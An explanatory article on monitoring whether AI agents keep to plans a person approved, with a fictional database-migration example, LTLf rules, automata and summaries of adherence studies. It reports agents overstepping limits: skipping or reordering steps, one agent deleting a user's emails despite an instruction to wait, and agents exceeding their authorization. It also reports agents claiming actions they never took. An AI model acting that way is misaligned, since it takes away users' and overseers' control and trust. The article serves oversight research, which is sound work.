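# Checking whether an AI agent's actions conform to the plan a human approved

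## What it means for an agent to keep to an approved plan

In work on AI agents, plan conformance is the relation between an agent's actions and a plan that a person approved beforehand. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling outside programs (its tools), reading the results and choosing its next call. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, describes this loop. A system or developer message lists the tools and the syntax each one expects. The model writes a message addressed to a tool, the tool's response is added to the conversation, and the model writes again until it marks its turn as over. Each request to a tool, with the tool's name and arguments, is a tool call. Many tool calls only look something up, but others send an email or delete a file. OpenAI asks for extra care with such actions because they can be difficult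 or impossible to reverse.

A plan breaks a task into steps, usually in an order and sometimes with conditions. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studies programming agents whose developers write the plan into the standing instructions, telling the agent to find the bug, reproduce it, patch it and validate the patch. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own plan before it starts. No person approves the plan in either study. A plan is approved when a person has accepted its steps, conditions and prohibitions before the agent begins to act, so even a harmless departure from it goes against what that person consented to.

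Plan approval is already an ordinary step in commercial coding tools. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has a plan mode in which the model reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, while the program blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a read-only stage with the same purpose. These blocks do not always prevent edits. According to xAI's *Plan Mode*, that company's version blocks the edit tools but not the command shell, so a shell command can still write to a file. Claude Code does not enforce its block in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass all permission checks.

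A plan is practical for a human to approve because it is short enough to read, arrives before anything irreversible has happened, and shows how the actions fit together. An engineer who approves tool calls one at a time sees a database change as a single command, with no indication of whether a backup came first. OpenAI calls confirming every step impractical and warns that people who must confirm trivial actions get into the habit of confirming everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single requests.

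### The running example

The following example is fictional. A company wants to change the structure of its customer database, a job that engineers call a migration. It keeps a staging system, on which to rehearse, and a production system, which its customers use. An agent proposes this plan, and an engineer approves it:

> 1. Back up the customer table.
> 2. Run the migration on staging.
> 3. If the tests pass, run it on production.
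> 4. Email the team a summary.
>
> Do not delete customer records.

A trace is the ordered record of the actions an agent has executed, with their arguments and results. It can be abbreviated by writing one letter for each action: b for the backup, s for the staging migration, t for the tests, p for the production migration, e for the email and d for a deletion. The tests pass in all three of the following runs.

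| Run | Trace | What happened |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| A | b s t p e | The agent took the steps in the order of the list |
| B | s t p b e | The backup came after the production migration, too late to protect the old data |
| C | s b t p e | The agent rehearsed on staging first, but the backup still preceded production |

Run A follows the plan, Run B does not, and Run C depends on how the plan is read. If the steps must happen in numbered order, Run C departs from the plan at its first action. If the engineer only wanted a backup to exist before anyone touched production, it follows the plan. Before a program can check anything, somebody has to choose between these readings and write the choice as a specification, a machine-readable statement of which traces count as following the plan. Formal notations such as LTLf, a temporal logic for finite traces, can express either reading exactly.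 A run conforms when the specification permits its trace. A deviation is a point at which the trace omits, reorders, alters or adds something in a way the specification does not permit.

A general-purpose score does not show which departures from the planned order matter. Liu and colleagues measure order by noting where each planned phase first appears in a trace, then dividing the size of the largest set of phases that keep their planned order by the total number of phases. If the tests count as a separate phase, the planned order is b s t p e. The phases first appear in the order s t p b e in Run B and s b t p e in Run C. In each run, at most four of the five phases keep their planned order, so both score 4/5, although only Run B changed production with no backup in place. This is a minor fault when comparing thousands of runs, which the measure was designed to do, but a serious one when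 checking a single run against a plan whose author put the backup first for a reason.

### Four questions about a run

It is easy to confuse whether a run follows its plan with whether the plan was good, whether the run obeyed standing rules (those that apply to every task), and whether it reached the goal. Suppose the company also forbids changes to production on weekdays. With small variations on the example, these four questions then have different answers.

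| Case | Good plan? | Follows the plan? | Obeys standing rules? | Reaches the goal? |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Run A on a Saturday, but production holds odd records that staging lacked and the migration fails there | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Run A on a Tuesday | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Run B on a Saturday, and nothing goes wrong | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The plan names the wrong table to back up; the agent follows it on a Saturday and nothing goes wrong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

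*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws part of this distinction by scoring goal fulfilment, plan quality and plan adherence separately, with a language model judging each. It notes that an agent can strictly follow a plan that does not solve the user's request. Its adherence score is close to conformance, but it compares the run with each planned or replanned step, so an agent that rewrites its plan halfway and then follows the new version can still score well. If a person approved the original plan, a conformance check also needs to cover the rewrite.

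How good a plan looks is a poor guide to whether it will work. Oota and colleagues had a model grade plans from 0 to 3 on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, and found that the correlation between a plan's grade and the task's success was never stronger than 0.181, positive or negative. With the model DeepSeek-V4, plans for step-by-step execution earned an average of 2.84 and succeeded in 64% of tasks, while plans for a search strategy earned 2.53 and succeeded in about 91%. The search strategy runs several candidate plans and keeps the most promising attempt, which gives it an advantage unrelated to how good any one plan looks. Most of the average grades are also near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate with success. An engineer who knows the company's database may well judge plans better than the small model that did the grading. Even so, approval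 does little to guarantee that a plan is good, and a conformance check adds nothing to that guarantee because it holds the agent to the approved plan whatever the plan's quality.

Cases where an agent meets the goal but breaks the rules are better documented. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) examines a run in which a simulated airline customer with seven reservations asks an agent to find scheduling conflicts and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, the database ended in the correct state, and the run got full marks on the benchmark, but it scored 85 out of 100 on AgentPex, the researchers' own tool. The agent had broken a standing rule four times by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. It had also skipped a step in the expected plan, which was to look the reservations up again to confirm the cancellations. AgentPex had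 predicted that plan from the task description and nobody had approved it, so skipping the step broke no agreement, though it would have mattered if a cancellation had failed silently.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models released in 2025 on simulated retail and airline service. They found that between 27% and 78% of the successes the benchmark reported concealed some violation, and they call these corrupt successes. The violations include misquoted policies and unanswered questions as well as forbidden actions, and the judge was GPT-5, one of the three models tested, so the range is not an estimate of how often agents take forbidden actions. The results do show that a good outcome doesn't prove the agent followed the proper procedure.

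### What approval covers

What a person agrees to by approving a plan depends partly on convention. OpenAI's convention is a "scope of autonomy" shared by the user and the assistant. It fixes which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (money spent, data accessed) and when the assistant must stop and ask. The assistant acts on its own within this scope, and in *Our approach to the Model Spec* OpenAI likewise expects an agent to fill in details while controlling its effects on the world. The assistant must get approval before going beyond the scope, even if the extra action seems to be in the user's interest. The same limits apply to any sub-agent it delegates to, and the permission expires at a set time unless the user confirms a new scope. These rules are an aim, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

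The document uses the example of a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists three steps (flights, three nights in a hotel near Canary Wharf, and local transport) and three limits (a budget of $4,000, the account to use, and a deadline of 24 hours). The migration plan has only one explicit limit, the ban on deleting customer records.

In the coding tool Claude Code, by contrast, accepting a plan switches the session to a permission mode that the user picks at the same time, such as manual review of each edit, or an automatic mode in which a second model reviews actions and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic defines these modes largely by kinds of action: reads, file edits, shell commands and network access. A rule about kinds of action cannot distinguish Run A from Run B, because both runs contain the same five actions. Such a rule can also block an action that is in the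 approved plan. For example, the automatic mode's default block list includes production deploys and migrations, which would cover step 3.

Under any convention, the migration plan leaves much open. It doesn't specify which tests to run, who is on the team, or whether the agent may retry a staging migration that fails halfway. If the tests fail, step 3 gives the agent no permission to touch production, but it is unclear whether the agent should still send the summary.

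An agent may also take actions that appear nowhere in the plan. For example, it might inspect the structure of the customer table between b and s, or clear old files off the staging server to make room. Oota and colleagues would pass both, since their order check ignores extra actions between declared steps. Liu and colleagues count a run as compliant only if it contains all the planned phases and no others, though they grant that an additional action is not necessarily bad. Given OpenAI's emphasis on side effects, a sensible default for an approved plan lies between these positions. It would allow unlisted lookups that change nothing and refer any unlisted action with a side effect to the person who approved the plan, so the agent could inspect the table but would have to ask before clearing the files. Even a lookup can have a side effect, however. OpenAI counts a web request that carries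 sensitive user data as one, even if the agent is only trying to read the page.

### The stages of a check

Checking a run against an approved plan takes five stages: specify, record, compare, respond and revise.

Specifying a plan means turning the approved text into rules that a program can apply, and tying the plan's words to specific tool calls. The second task is harder than it looks. For example, if the migration script drops duplicate rows from the customer table, running it could count as p, d, or both. OpenAI suggests a semi-structured record with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost, constraints on tools and free text. Such a record captures limits well, but it has no dedicated field for order, which is what distinguishes Run A from Run B. Leaving a rule in ordinary conversation is also risky. Claude Code's automatic mode respects boundaries such as "don't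 push" by rereading the conversation at each check, and Anthropic warns that a boundary can disappear when the program condenses a long conversation to save space.

Recording means capturing the trace, preferably from the tool calls and their results rather than from the agent's own account, because the two can differ. One of the faults that Cao and colleagues test for is an agent claiming to have taken an action that it never executed.

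A monitor is a program outside the agent that compares the trace with the specification and gives a verdict. The idea comes from runtime verification, the study of how to observe a running system and raise an alarm when it misbehaves. The taxonomy in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019) treats the specification as an input that people design before the system runs, and the monitor as something to generate from it. A monitor that works during the run has seen only the beginning of the trace, so *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) allows three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. For the rule that a backup must precede the production migration, the verdict is inconclusive after s alone. It becomes permanently true once b happens, but if p happens first, as in Run B, it becomes permanently false. For the ban on deletion, the verdict stays inconclusive until a deletion occurs or the run ends,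 because the next action could always be d.

A system can respond to a bad verdict by logging it, alerting a person, or using enforcement, which means blocking, delaying or changing an action before it takes effect. *Soteria* (2026), a system that pairs verified plans with checks at run time, blocked a call in a cancellation task when the model tried to skip a check that the plan required. It returned an error listing the actions available at that point, and the model corrected itself over the next two steps. The same response in Run B would stop the agent at p, its third action, and the agent could still make the backup first.

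A plan must be revised when it no longer fits the circumstances. If the staging server runs out of space, the agent may propose to enlarge the disk and start again, and someone must decide whether the engineer's approval covers this. An amended plan that allows only what the original allowed, for instance by naming the exact tests to run, differs from one that permits new actions on production. OpenAI requires the original user or developer to approve any change to the scope. Once they approve a change, the specification must be updated too, or the monitor will keep comparing the agent's actions with the old plan.

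## How far agents follow a plan that nothing enforces

Most agents receive their plan as text in the prompt, and nothing in the software enforces it. Liu et al. and Oota et al. found that agents often departed from their plans, at rates that varied widely between models and tasks.

### A standard plan for fixing bugs

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and test a software project's code. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub. The standard plan has four phases: navigation, reproduction, patching and validation. Four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) worked under eight settings. One setting used the standard plan and another gave no plan. Two removed a phase (reproduction or validation), and two added one (running the project's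 existing tests or summarizing the changes). Another moved patching ahead of reproduction, and the last repeated the standard plan every five steps.

A program labels each action with its phase. For example, opening a file counts as navigation. Writing a new test counts as reproduction before the first code edit and as validation after it. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels matched the program's almost perfectly.

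The compliance score then depends on four counts: m, the number of phases in the plan; k, the number of those phases that appear in the trace; r, the number that keep their planned order, as counted earlier for Runs B and C; and x, the number of distinct phases in the trace that are not in the plan. The table applies the formulas to the migration example, with the tests as a separate phase, so m is 5. The last column adds a case in which the agent takes all five steps in order and then deletes customer records.

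| Measure | Formula | Run B | Run C | Run A plus a deletion |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Phase compliance | k / m | 5/5 = 1 | 5/5 = 1 | 5/5 = 1 |
| Order compliance | r / m | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 5/5 = 1 |
| Phase fidelity | m / (m + x) | 5/5 = 1 | 5/5 = 1 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Overall compliance | Cube root of the product | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The overall score is a geometric mean, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. The run with the deletion still scores higher than Run C, even though it breaks the plan's only prohibition and the engineer might well accept Run C. The formulas treat a plan as an ordered list of phases and have no term for a prohibition, so an unplanned phase lowers the score by the same amount whether it is a deletion or a harmless lookup.

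The four models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small closely followed the planned phases in order but often did extra work, such as running the project's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing, with a phase fidelity of 0.99, but it frequently skipped phases or took them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy problems, where the bug report tends to reveal where the fault is, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

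Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely in runs that fixed the bug than in runs that failed. The other two models showed no significant difference. GPT-5 mini's failed runs were, if anything, more compliant, which fits its tendency to take shortcuts on easy problems. These correlations can't show that following the plan causes success. Better evidence comes from the runs without a plan, in which all four models fixed fewer bugs. The two DeepSeek models had the largest drops, although DeepSeek-R1 had followed the plan least when given one.

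Poor plans did more harm than having no plan. GPT-5 mini performed much worse when the plan left out validation, because it relied on that phase to catch and repair bad patches. Leaving out reproduction lowered the success of all four models. DeepSeek-R1's results in that setting are hard to interpret, however, because in 349 cases it wrote its tool calls as plain text, which the program could not execute, and its low compliance partly reflects runs that broke down early. The general result still matters to approvers, because an agent working from an incomplete plan can do worse than one that falls back on its own routine.

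The researchers repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems that models are less likely to have seen in training. Compliance was 13% lower on average, and many runs went back and forth between navigation and patching without reaching validation. The comparison used only the 31 tasks that at least one model could solve under the standard plan. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the measured rates may not hold for current agents.

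### Plans that agents write for themselves

Oota and colleagues tested three newer models, though not the strongest available, on four benchmarks: ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified, and two sets of website tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena. Each model first wrote a plan, then had it available as text throughout a generic loop called ReAct, in which the model reasons, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. The loop didn't depend on the plan.

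A rule-based verifier decided whether each run had preserved its plan. It discarded any text in the plan that described no action, then tried to match each remaining step to an action in the trace by what the action did and what it acted on. A run passed only if every step the verifier could score had a match in the planned order, but extra actions in between were allowed. In one household task, the plan was to go to the countertop, take the mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The run passed even though the agent visited a second countertop before it found the mug.

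This rule, applied to the migration plan in its numbered order, would pass Run A and fail Runs B and C. It would also pass the run that ends by deleting customer records, because the deletion is only an extra action.

The table gives the percentage of runs that preserved their plan, first overall and then by the number of steps in the plan.

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
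| :-- | :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27 | 53 | 37 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 24 | 67 | 37 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| | Gemma 4 | 22 | 92 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 45 | 73 | 39 | 31 | 10 | 6 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 36 | 62 | 32 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| | Gemma 4 | 28 | 70 | 25 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 25 | 33 | 26 | 16 | 21 | 0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 24 | 48 | 22 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
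| | Gemma 4 | 12 | 33 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 68 | 85 | 69 | 64 | 45 | 25 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 42 | 66 | 59 | 40 | 18 | 5 |
| | Gemma 4 | 61 | 76 | 66 | 54 | 52 | 33 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for how often agents kept to their plans on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, but Gemma's rate on SWE-bench was below that range, at 12%. Agents kept to their plans more often on WebArena. Some of the results for long plans are based on very few runs, particularly on ALFWorld.

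Models follow longer plans less often in every row, partly because one missing step fails the whole run. A model that keeps each step 90% of the time would preserve 59% of five-step plans and 35% of ten-step plans. The drop on ALFWorld is steeper than this effect alone would produce. If Gemma kept every step at a constant rate, its 50% for plans of four or five steps would imply between 29% and 43% for six or seven, but the measured figure is 5%. Longer plans may belong to harder tasks, and each run had a limit of 24 actions, which a long plan with some searching could easily use up.

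Hierarchical plans, which divide the goal into subgoals and the subgoals into smaller steps, survived in at most 11% of runs on ALFWorld, compared with 31–49% for plans meant to be carried out one step at a time. The hierarchical plans were also about twice as long, so these figures can't separate the effect of structure from that of length.

A failed check does not always mean the agent broke a commitment. A step-by-step plan allows the agent to revise the remaining steps as it learns more, but the verifier compares the run with the original steps. The verdicts are also uncertain. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71%. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35, and the verifier's kappa with each of them was 0.31 and 0.34. The first study's near-perfect agreement suggests that it is easy to decide which phase a single action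 belongs to, but people disagree about whether a whole run followed a plan written in ordinary language.

### Building the plan into the control flow

Oota and colleagues also tried a stronger arrangement, in which the model chooses one of four types of plan and a program runs it with an executor built for that type. The predefined executor works through a fixed list of steps. The sequential executor runs one step, reads the result and may revise the rest. The hierarchical executor hands subgoals to separate workers and combines their results, while the search executor keeps the most promising of up to four attempts. In each case the program's control flow determines what happens next, so the agent can't silently jump to a later step.

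DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld with the search executor, and from 0.36 to 0.44 on SWE-bench Verified with the hierarchical executor. Each was the best of the four executors on that benchmark, chosen after the results were known. The table compares them with the predefined executor and with the model's own choice of plan type.

| Benchmark (DeepSeek-V4) | Plan as text only | Predefined executor | Model chooses the type | Best executor |
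| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| ALFWorld | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.92 (search) |
| Mind2Web | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.44 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.58 (search) |

The predefined executor is the closest comparison to an approved plan because it is the only one that commits to a single list of steps before starting. Its gains with this model were modest, and on WebArena it did worse than the plan as text. The large improvement on ALFWorld came from the search executor, which resets the environment before each attempt. Repetition alone doesn't explain it, since three independent ReAct runs with the same judge choosing between them reached only 0.53. But a company can't reset its production database or unsend an email, so the search executor's results mostly don't apply to the migration plan.

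Fixing the order of the steps doesn't guarantee that the agent completes them. On SWE-bench, the hierarchical executor finished only 16% of the planned steps with DeepSeek-V4 and 27% with Qwen3.6. It completed the full plan in fewer than 1% of tasks, but it had the highest success rate of the four executors. The predefined executor completed 87% of its steps on ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V4 but 30% on SWE-bench. A conformance check would therefore have to confirm both that the program started the steps in the right order and that each step took effect.

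### Broken instructions in everyday use

Agents have also broken explicit instructions in ordinary use. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case from 23 February 2026 involving Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her real email account, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. The real inbox was much larger, and the agent started deleting messages. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

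As with plan approval, the agent was supposed to propose actions first and act only after consent, but this instruction existed only as a sentence in the conversation. It appears to have been lost when the program condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. When Yue later asked whether it remembered the instruction, the agent said that it did and that it had violated it. That answer is poor evidence about the cause, because Yue had just restated the instruction in the question.

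Agents have failed to stop in other cases too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of reported incidents, describes some in which people could not control the agent through the channel they used to instruct it, and only action from outside the conversation ended the behaviour. It classifies 261 of 695 cases as "boundary violation", meaning that the agent went beyond the task as the user understood it. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorts users' reports of failed delegation, 498 reports (7.5%) concern actions outside the intended scope. Another 276 (4.2%) concern consequential or hard-to-reverse actions that the agent took without asking. One user wanted only recommendations, but the agent began rewriting the document.

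These counts show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often they occur per task, because people have little reason to report a run that went well. They also show that failures can occur without an attacker. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collected 44 real cases in which the person and the agent were both benign and the agent still exceeded its instructions.

### Why agents depart from the plan

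Context length is the explanation that best fits the email incident. As a run grows, the plan makes up a smaller share of what the model reads, alongside file contents, error messages and its own earlier reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the plan every five steps. The reminders improved all four models' success rates, but compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and barely changed for the others. Even with reminders, overall compliance ranged from 0.42 for DeepSeek-R1's failed runs to 0.92 for Devstral-small's successful ones. The plan's shrinking share of the context is therefore probably one cause among several. If it were the main cause, reminders should have made the other models noticeably more compliant.

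Habits from training are another likely cause. With no plan, Devstral-small still went through most of the standard phases in order, whereas the DeepSeek models mostly went straight from navigation to patching. When the plan omitted reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often wrote reproduction tests anyway. When the plan put the patch before reproduction, Devstral-small's successful runs had an average order score of 0.75, the same score a run gets for keeping the old order. However, the labelling rule, as the paper describes it, counts any new test after the first edit as validation, so a run that followed the new order might not have received credit for it.

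These experiments establish that each model has a default routine that competes with the plan, but not where the routine comes from, since nobody retrained a model to see whether the routine changed. The researchers call their account of the root causes speculation. They also suggest that models may have memorized solutions to the benchmark's problems, and that DeepSeek-R1's training favoured short-term rewards. The lower compliance on SWE-bench Pro is consistent with memorization, but those problems are also harder, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

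Another conjecture is that agents choose each action mainly in response to the latest observation, so that after an error message, the model fixes the error immediately without returning to the plan. The results with purpose-built executors are compatible with this, because those executors decide the next step without relying on the model to recall the plan. But they also change how many times the program calls the model and how it divides up the work, so the results don't isolate the effect of the latest observation.

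An agent that lacks the skill to carry out an approved step may try something that nobody approved. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave web agents correct plans based on experts' annotations of 104 tasks on live websites. An agent using the small model gpt-5-nano completed every step in only 38.5% of the plans. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page. When it got stuck, it often ran a web search or guessed a web address, and nearly 17% of its actions took place outside the website that the task required.

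Whether agents keep to a plan also depends on which actions they are offered. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) tested agents on shared infrastructure whose technical permissions allowed more than their delegated task did. Agents went beyond the task only when the listed options included an action outside it. When such an option was available, a competitive objective led agents to take it, and stating the payoff made this more likely. Some newer models declined, but not reliably, and for reasons unrelated to the limits of the task.

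For the migration plan, this suggests that leaving a delete command off the agent's list of options would protect customer records better than a written ban alone. Leaving commands off the list wouldn't help ensure that the backup runs before the production migration, because the agent needs both actions and only their order matters.

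## Turning an approved plan into a specification a monitor can read

The specification writer first defines a vocabulary, the list of actions, arguments and results that the rules may mention. The writer then goes through the plan clause by clause and states each requirement in that vocabulary.

### From the plan's wording to a list of rules

*VIGIL* (2026), a system that checks agents' behaviour against written policies, collects its vocabulary from the run. A plan that needs approval before the run has to take its vocabulary from the definitions of the agent's tools. In the migration example, b can stand for a call to the backup tool with the customer table as its argument, and s and p for calls to the migration tool with staging and production as their respective targets. The tests need two letters, t for a run that passes and f for one that fails, because step 3 depends on their result.

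A fixed vocabulary also makes it possible to detect rules that use undefined names. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to write formal rules for 97 tasks using a given list of names. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, used names outside the list in 419 of 655 formulas, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 1 of 494. In a second arrangement, the model only chose among ten fixed forms of rule and filled in the names, and ordinary code checked the names and wrote the formula. None of the resulting 182 formulas used a name outside the list. Checking names doesn't establish whether a rule captures what the plan meant.

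With the vocabulary in place, the author has eight things to settle.

| What to settle | A loose reading of the migration plan |
| :-- | :-- |
| Required steps | The email always; the production migration if the tests pass |
| Order | The backup, the staging migration and a passed test come before production |
| Argument limits | The backup covers the customer table; the email goes only to the team |
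| Branches | After failed tests, no production migration, but the email still goes out |
| Repetitions | The agent may repeat the staging migration and the tests |
| Prohibitions | No deletion of customer records |
| Permitted extras | Lookups that change nothing; any other unlisted action goes to the engineer |
| Condition for being finished | The agent has sent the email |

Some entries, such as those on retries and on the email after failed tests, fill gaps in the plan. The engineer should confirm these choices, because otherwise whoever writes the specification makes them for the engineer.

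Limits on a call's arguments often need their own notation. *MENTOR* (2026), which sits between an agent and its tools, uses temporal logic for the order of calls and a separate set of constraints for argument values. Some limits also connect two calls. In *Soteria*, a rule for an airline agent permits a cancellation only after an earlier call has confirmed that no flight on the same reservation has been flown. Another rule requires a refund amount to come from the output of an earlier lookup. The migration plan similarly needs a rule that the backup and the migration use the same table, because a rule that checked only tool names would accept a backup of the wrong table.

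*Soteria* used a language model to draft its formal rules. The researchers then checked the written policy themselves, clause by clause, to confirm that every enforceable rule about changing data had at least one formal counterpart.

### Six forms for the rules

The same requirements can take several forms, which differ in what they can express.

| Form | What it expresses well | What it leaves out or handles badly |
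| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Ordered list | One fixed sequence of steps | Prohibitions, conditions and steps whose order is free |
| Finite automaton | An exact set of traces, including loops | Unlimited data values; many independent rules need many states |
| LTLf | Order, obligations and prohibitions, each as a separate formula | Comparisons between arbitrary arguments; a few patterns of repetition |
| DECLARE rules | Common LTLf formulas under readable names | Requirements that no template covers |
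| Preconditions and postconditions | What must be true of the system before and after each step | Steps that no later step depends on |
| Restricted program code | Branches, loops and data passed between steps | Free order, unless the author writes out each order |

Agents already produce plans in some of these forms. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes numbered lists, structured files that specify the tool required for each step, and dependency graphs. A graph is more flexible than a list because it can place b and s before p without fixing the order of b and s.

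Ways of writing the specification also differ in how they treat actions it doesn't mention. Di Ciccio and Montali (2022), in *Declarative Process Specifications*, call a model closed if it allows only the runs it describes, and open if it allows every run that breaks no rule. Lists and programs are closed, whereas sets of LTLf or DECLARE rules are open. An open specification of the migration plan therefore needs a rule against unlisted actions with side effects, such as clearing files off the staging server. A closed specification needs an exemption for harmless lookups, which a monitor can provide by dropping them from the trace before checking the rest.

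### The strict and loose versions in LTLf

LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, suits agents because their runs end. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for agents, also defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions and uses LTLf to evaluate it. An LTLf formula is true or false at each position in a trace, and a trace satisfies the formula if it is true at the first position. The formula b is true at every position where the action is b. The signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine formulas, and temporal operators make a formula's truth at one position depend on later positions.

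| Operator | When it is true at a position |
| :-- | :-- |
| X φ (next) | Another action follows, and φ is true there |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true here or at some later position |
| G φ (always) | φ is true here and at every later position |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true here or later, and φ is true at every position before that |
| φ W ψ (weak until) | φ U ψ is true, or φ stays true to the end of the trace |

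A rule that forbids a deletion immediately after some step should use `¬X d` rather than `X ¬d`. At the last action of a trace, `¬X d` is true, but `X ¬d` is false because nothing follows, so a rule that uses `X ¬d` would also reject a run that stops at that step.

The strict version of the migration plan permits a single trace, b s t p e:

`b ∧ X(s ∧ X(t ∧ X(p ∧ X(e ∧ ¬X true))))`

The last part, `¬X true`, means that no action follows the email. Runs B and C both begin with s, so both fail at the first position. The strict version also doesn't allow for failed tests. After b s f, nothing the agent does can satisfy it, even if the agent doesn't touch production and reports the failure. An author who wants a fixed order would have to add a second permitted sequence, such as b s f e.

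The loose version lists only what must come before production, the ban and the email:

`(¬p W b) ∧ (¬p W s) ∧ (¬p W t) ∧ G ¬d ∧ F e`

The first part means that production stays untouched until a backup happens. Weak until is the right operator because a run that never reaches production needs no backup. `¬p U b` would require a backup in every run. In Run B, p is the third action and no b precedes it, so the formula is false whatever happens afterwards. In Run C, b, s and t all precede p, no deletion occurs and the email follows, so the formula is true. The strict version rejects both runs, and the loose version rejects only Run B.

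The loose version also accepts some traces the engineer would not want, including those below. An extra rule excludes each one.

| Trace | What went wrong | Rule that excludes it |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| e | The agent only sent an email | `F (t ∨ f)` |
| b s t e | The tests passed, but production never changed | `G(t → F(p ∨ f))` |
| b t s p e | The tests ran before the staging migration | `¬t W s` |
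| b s t f p e | A repeated test failed just before production | `G(f → (¬p W t))` |
| e b s t p | The summary went out before the work | `G(p → F e)` |

Runs A and C satisfy all five extra rules. Run A should fail, but it passes because a rule about what precedes p holds trivially when p never occurs, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. Testing a draft specification on short good and bad runs like these is a practical way to find such gaps before a monitor uses it.

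### The loose version as an automaton

A monitor can apply an LTLf formula by converting it into a finite automaton, which has a set of states, a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each state and action. The automaton accepts a trace that ends in an accepting state. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, give an algorithm for building an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

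Three states are enough for the backup rule `¬p W b` alone, one for each verdict a monitor can give (inconclusive, satisfied or violated). Di Ciccio and Montali combine rules by taking the product of the rules' automata, which tracks every rule at once. For the three ordering rules in the loose version, the product only needs to record which of b, s and t have happened. The first column of the table shows the current state, and the other columns show the state after each action.

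| Done so far | b | s | t | p |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Nothing | b | s | t | Violated |
| b | b | b, s | b, t | Violated |
| s | b, s | s | s, t | Violated |
| t | b, t | s, t | t | Violated |
| b, s | b, s | b, s | b, s, t | Violated |
| b, t | b, t | b, s, t | b, t | Violated |
| s, t | b, s, t | s, t | s, t | Violated |
| b, s, t | b, s, t | b, s, t | b, s, t | b, s, t |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

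Other actions don't change the state, and every state except "Violated" is accepting. Run B moves from "Nothing" to "s", then "s, t", and then "Violated" when p occurs. Run C passes through "s" and "b, s" to "b, s, t", where the table permits p.

Each further prerequisite for p doubles the number of states other than "Violated", so ten prerequisites would give 1,024 such states. The number of states in De Giacomo and colleagues' construction can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. A monitor can avoid this growth by running one small automaton per rule, but it may then fail to detect a conflict between two rules until the agent breaks one of them.

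Automata can also express slightly more than LTLf. De Giacomo and colleagues note that LTLf is strictly less expressive than regular expressions, which describe the same sets of traces as finite automata. For example, a two-state automaton can require an even number of server restarts, which no LTLf formula can do, though few plans are likely to need such a rule.

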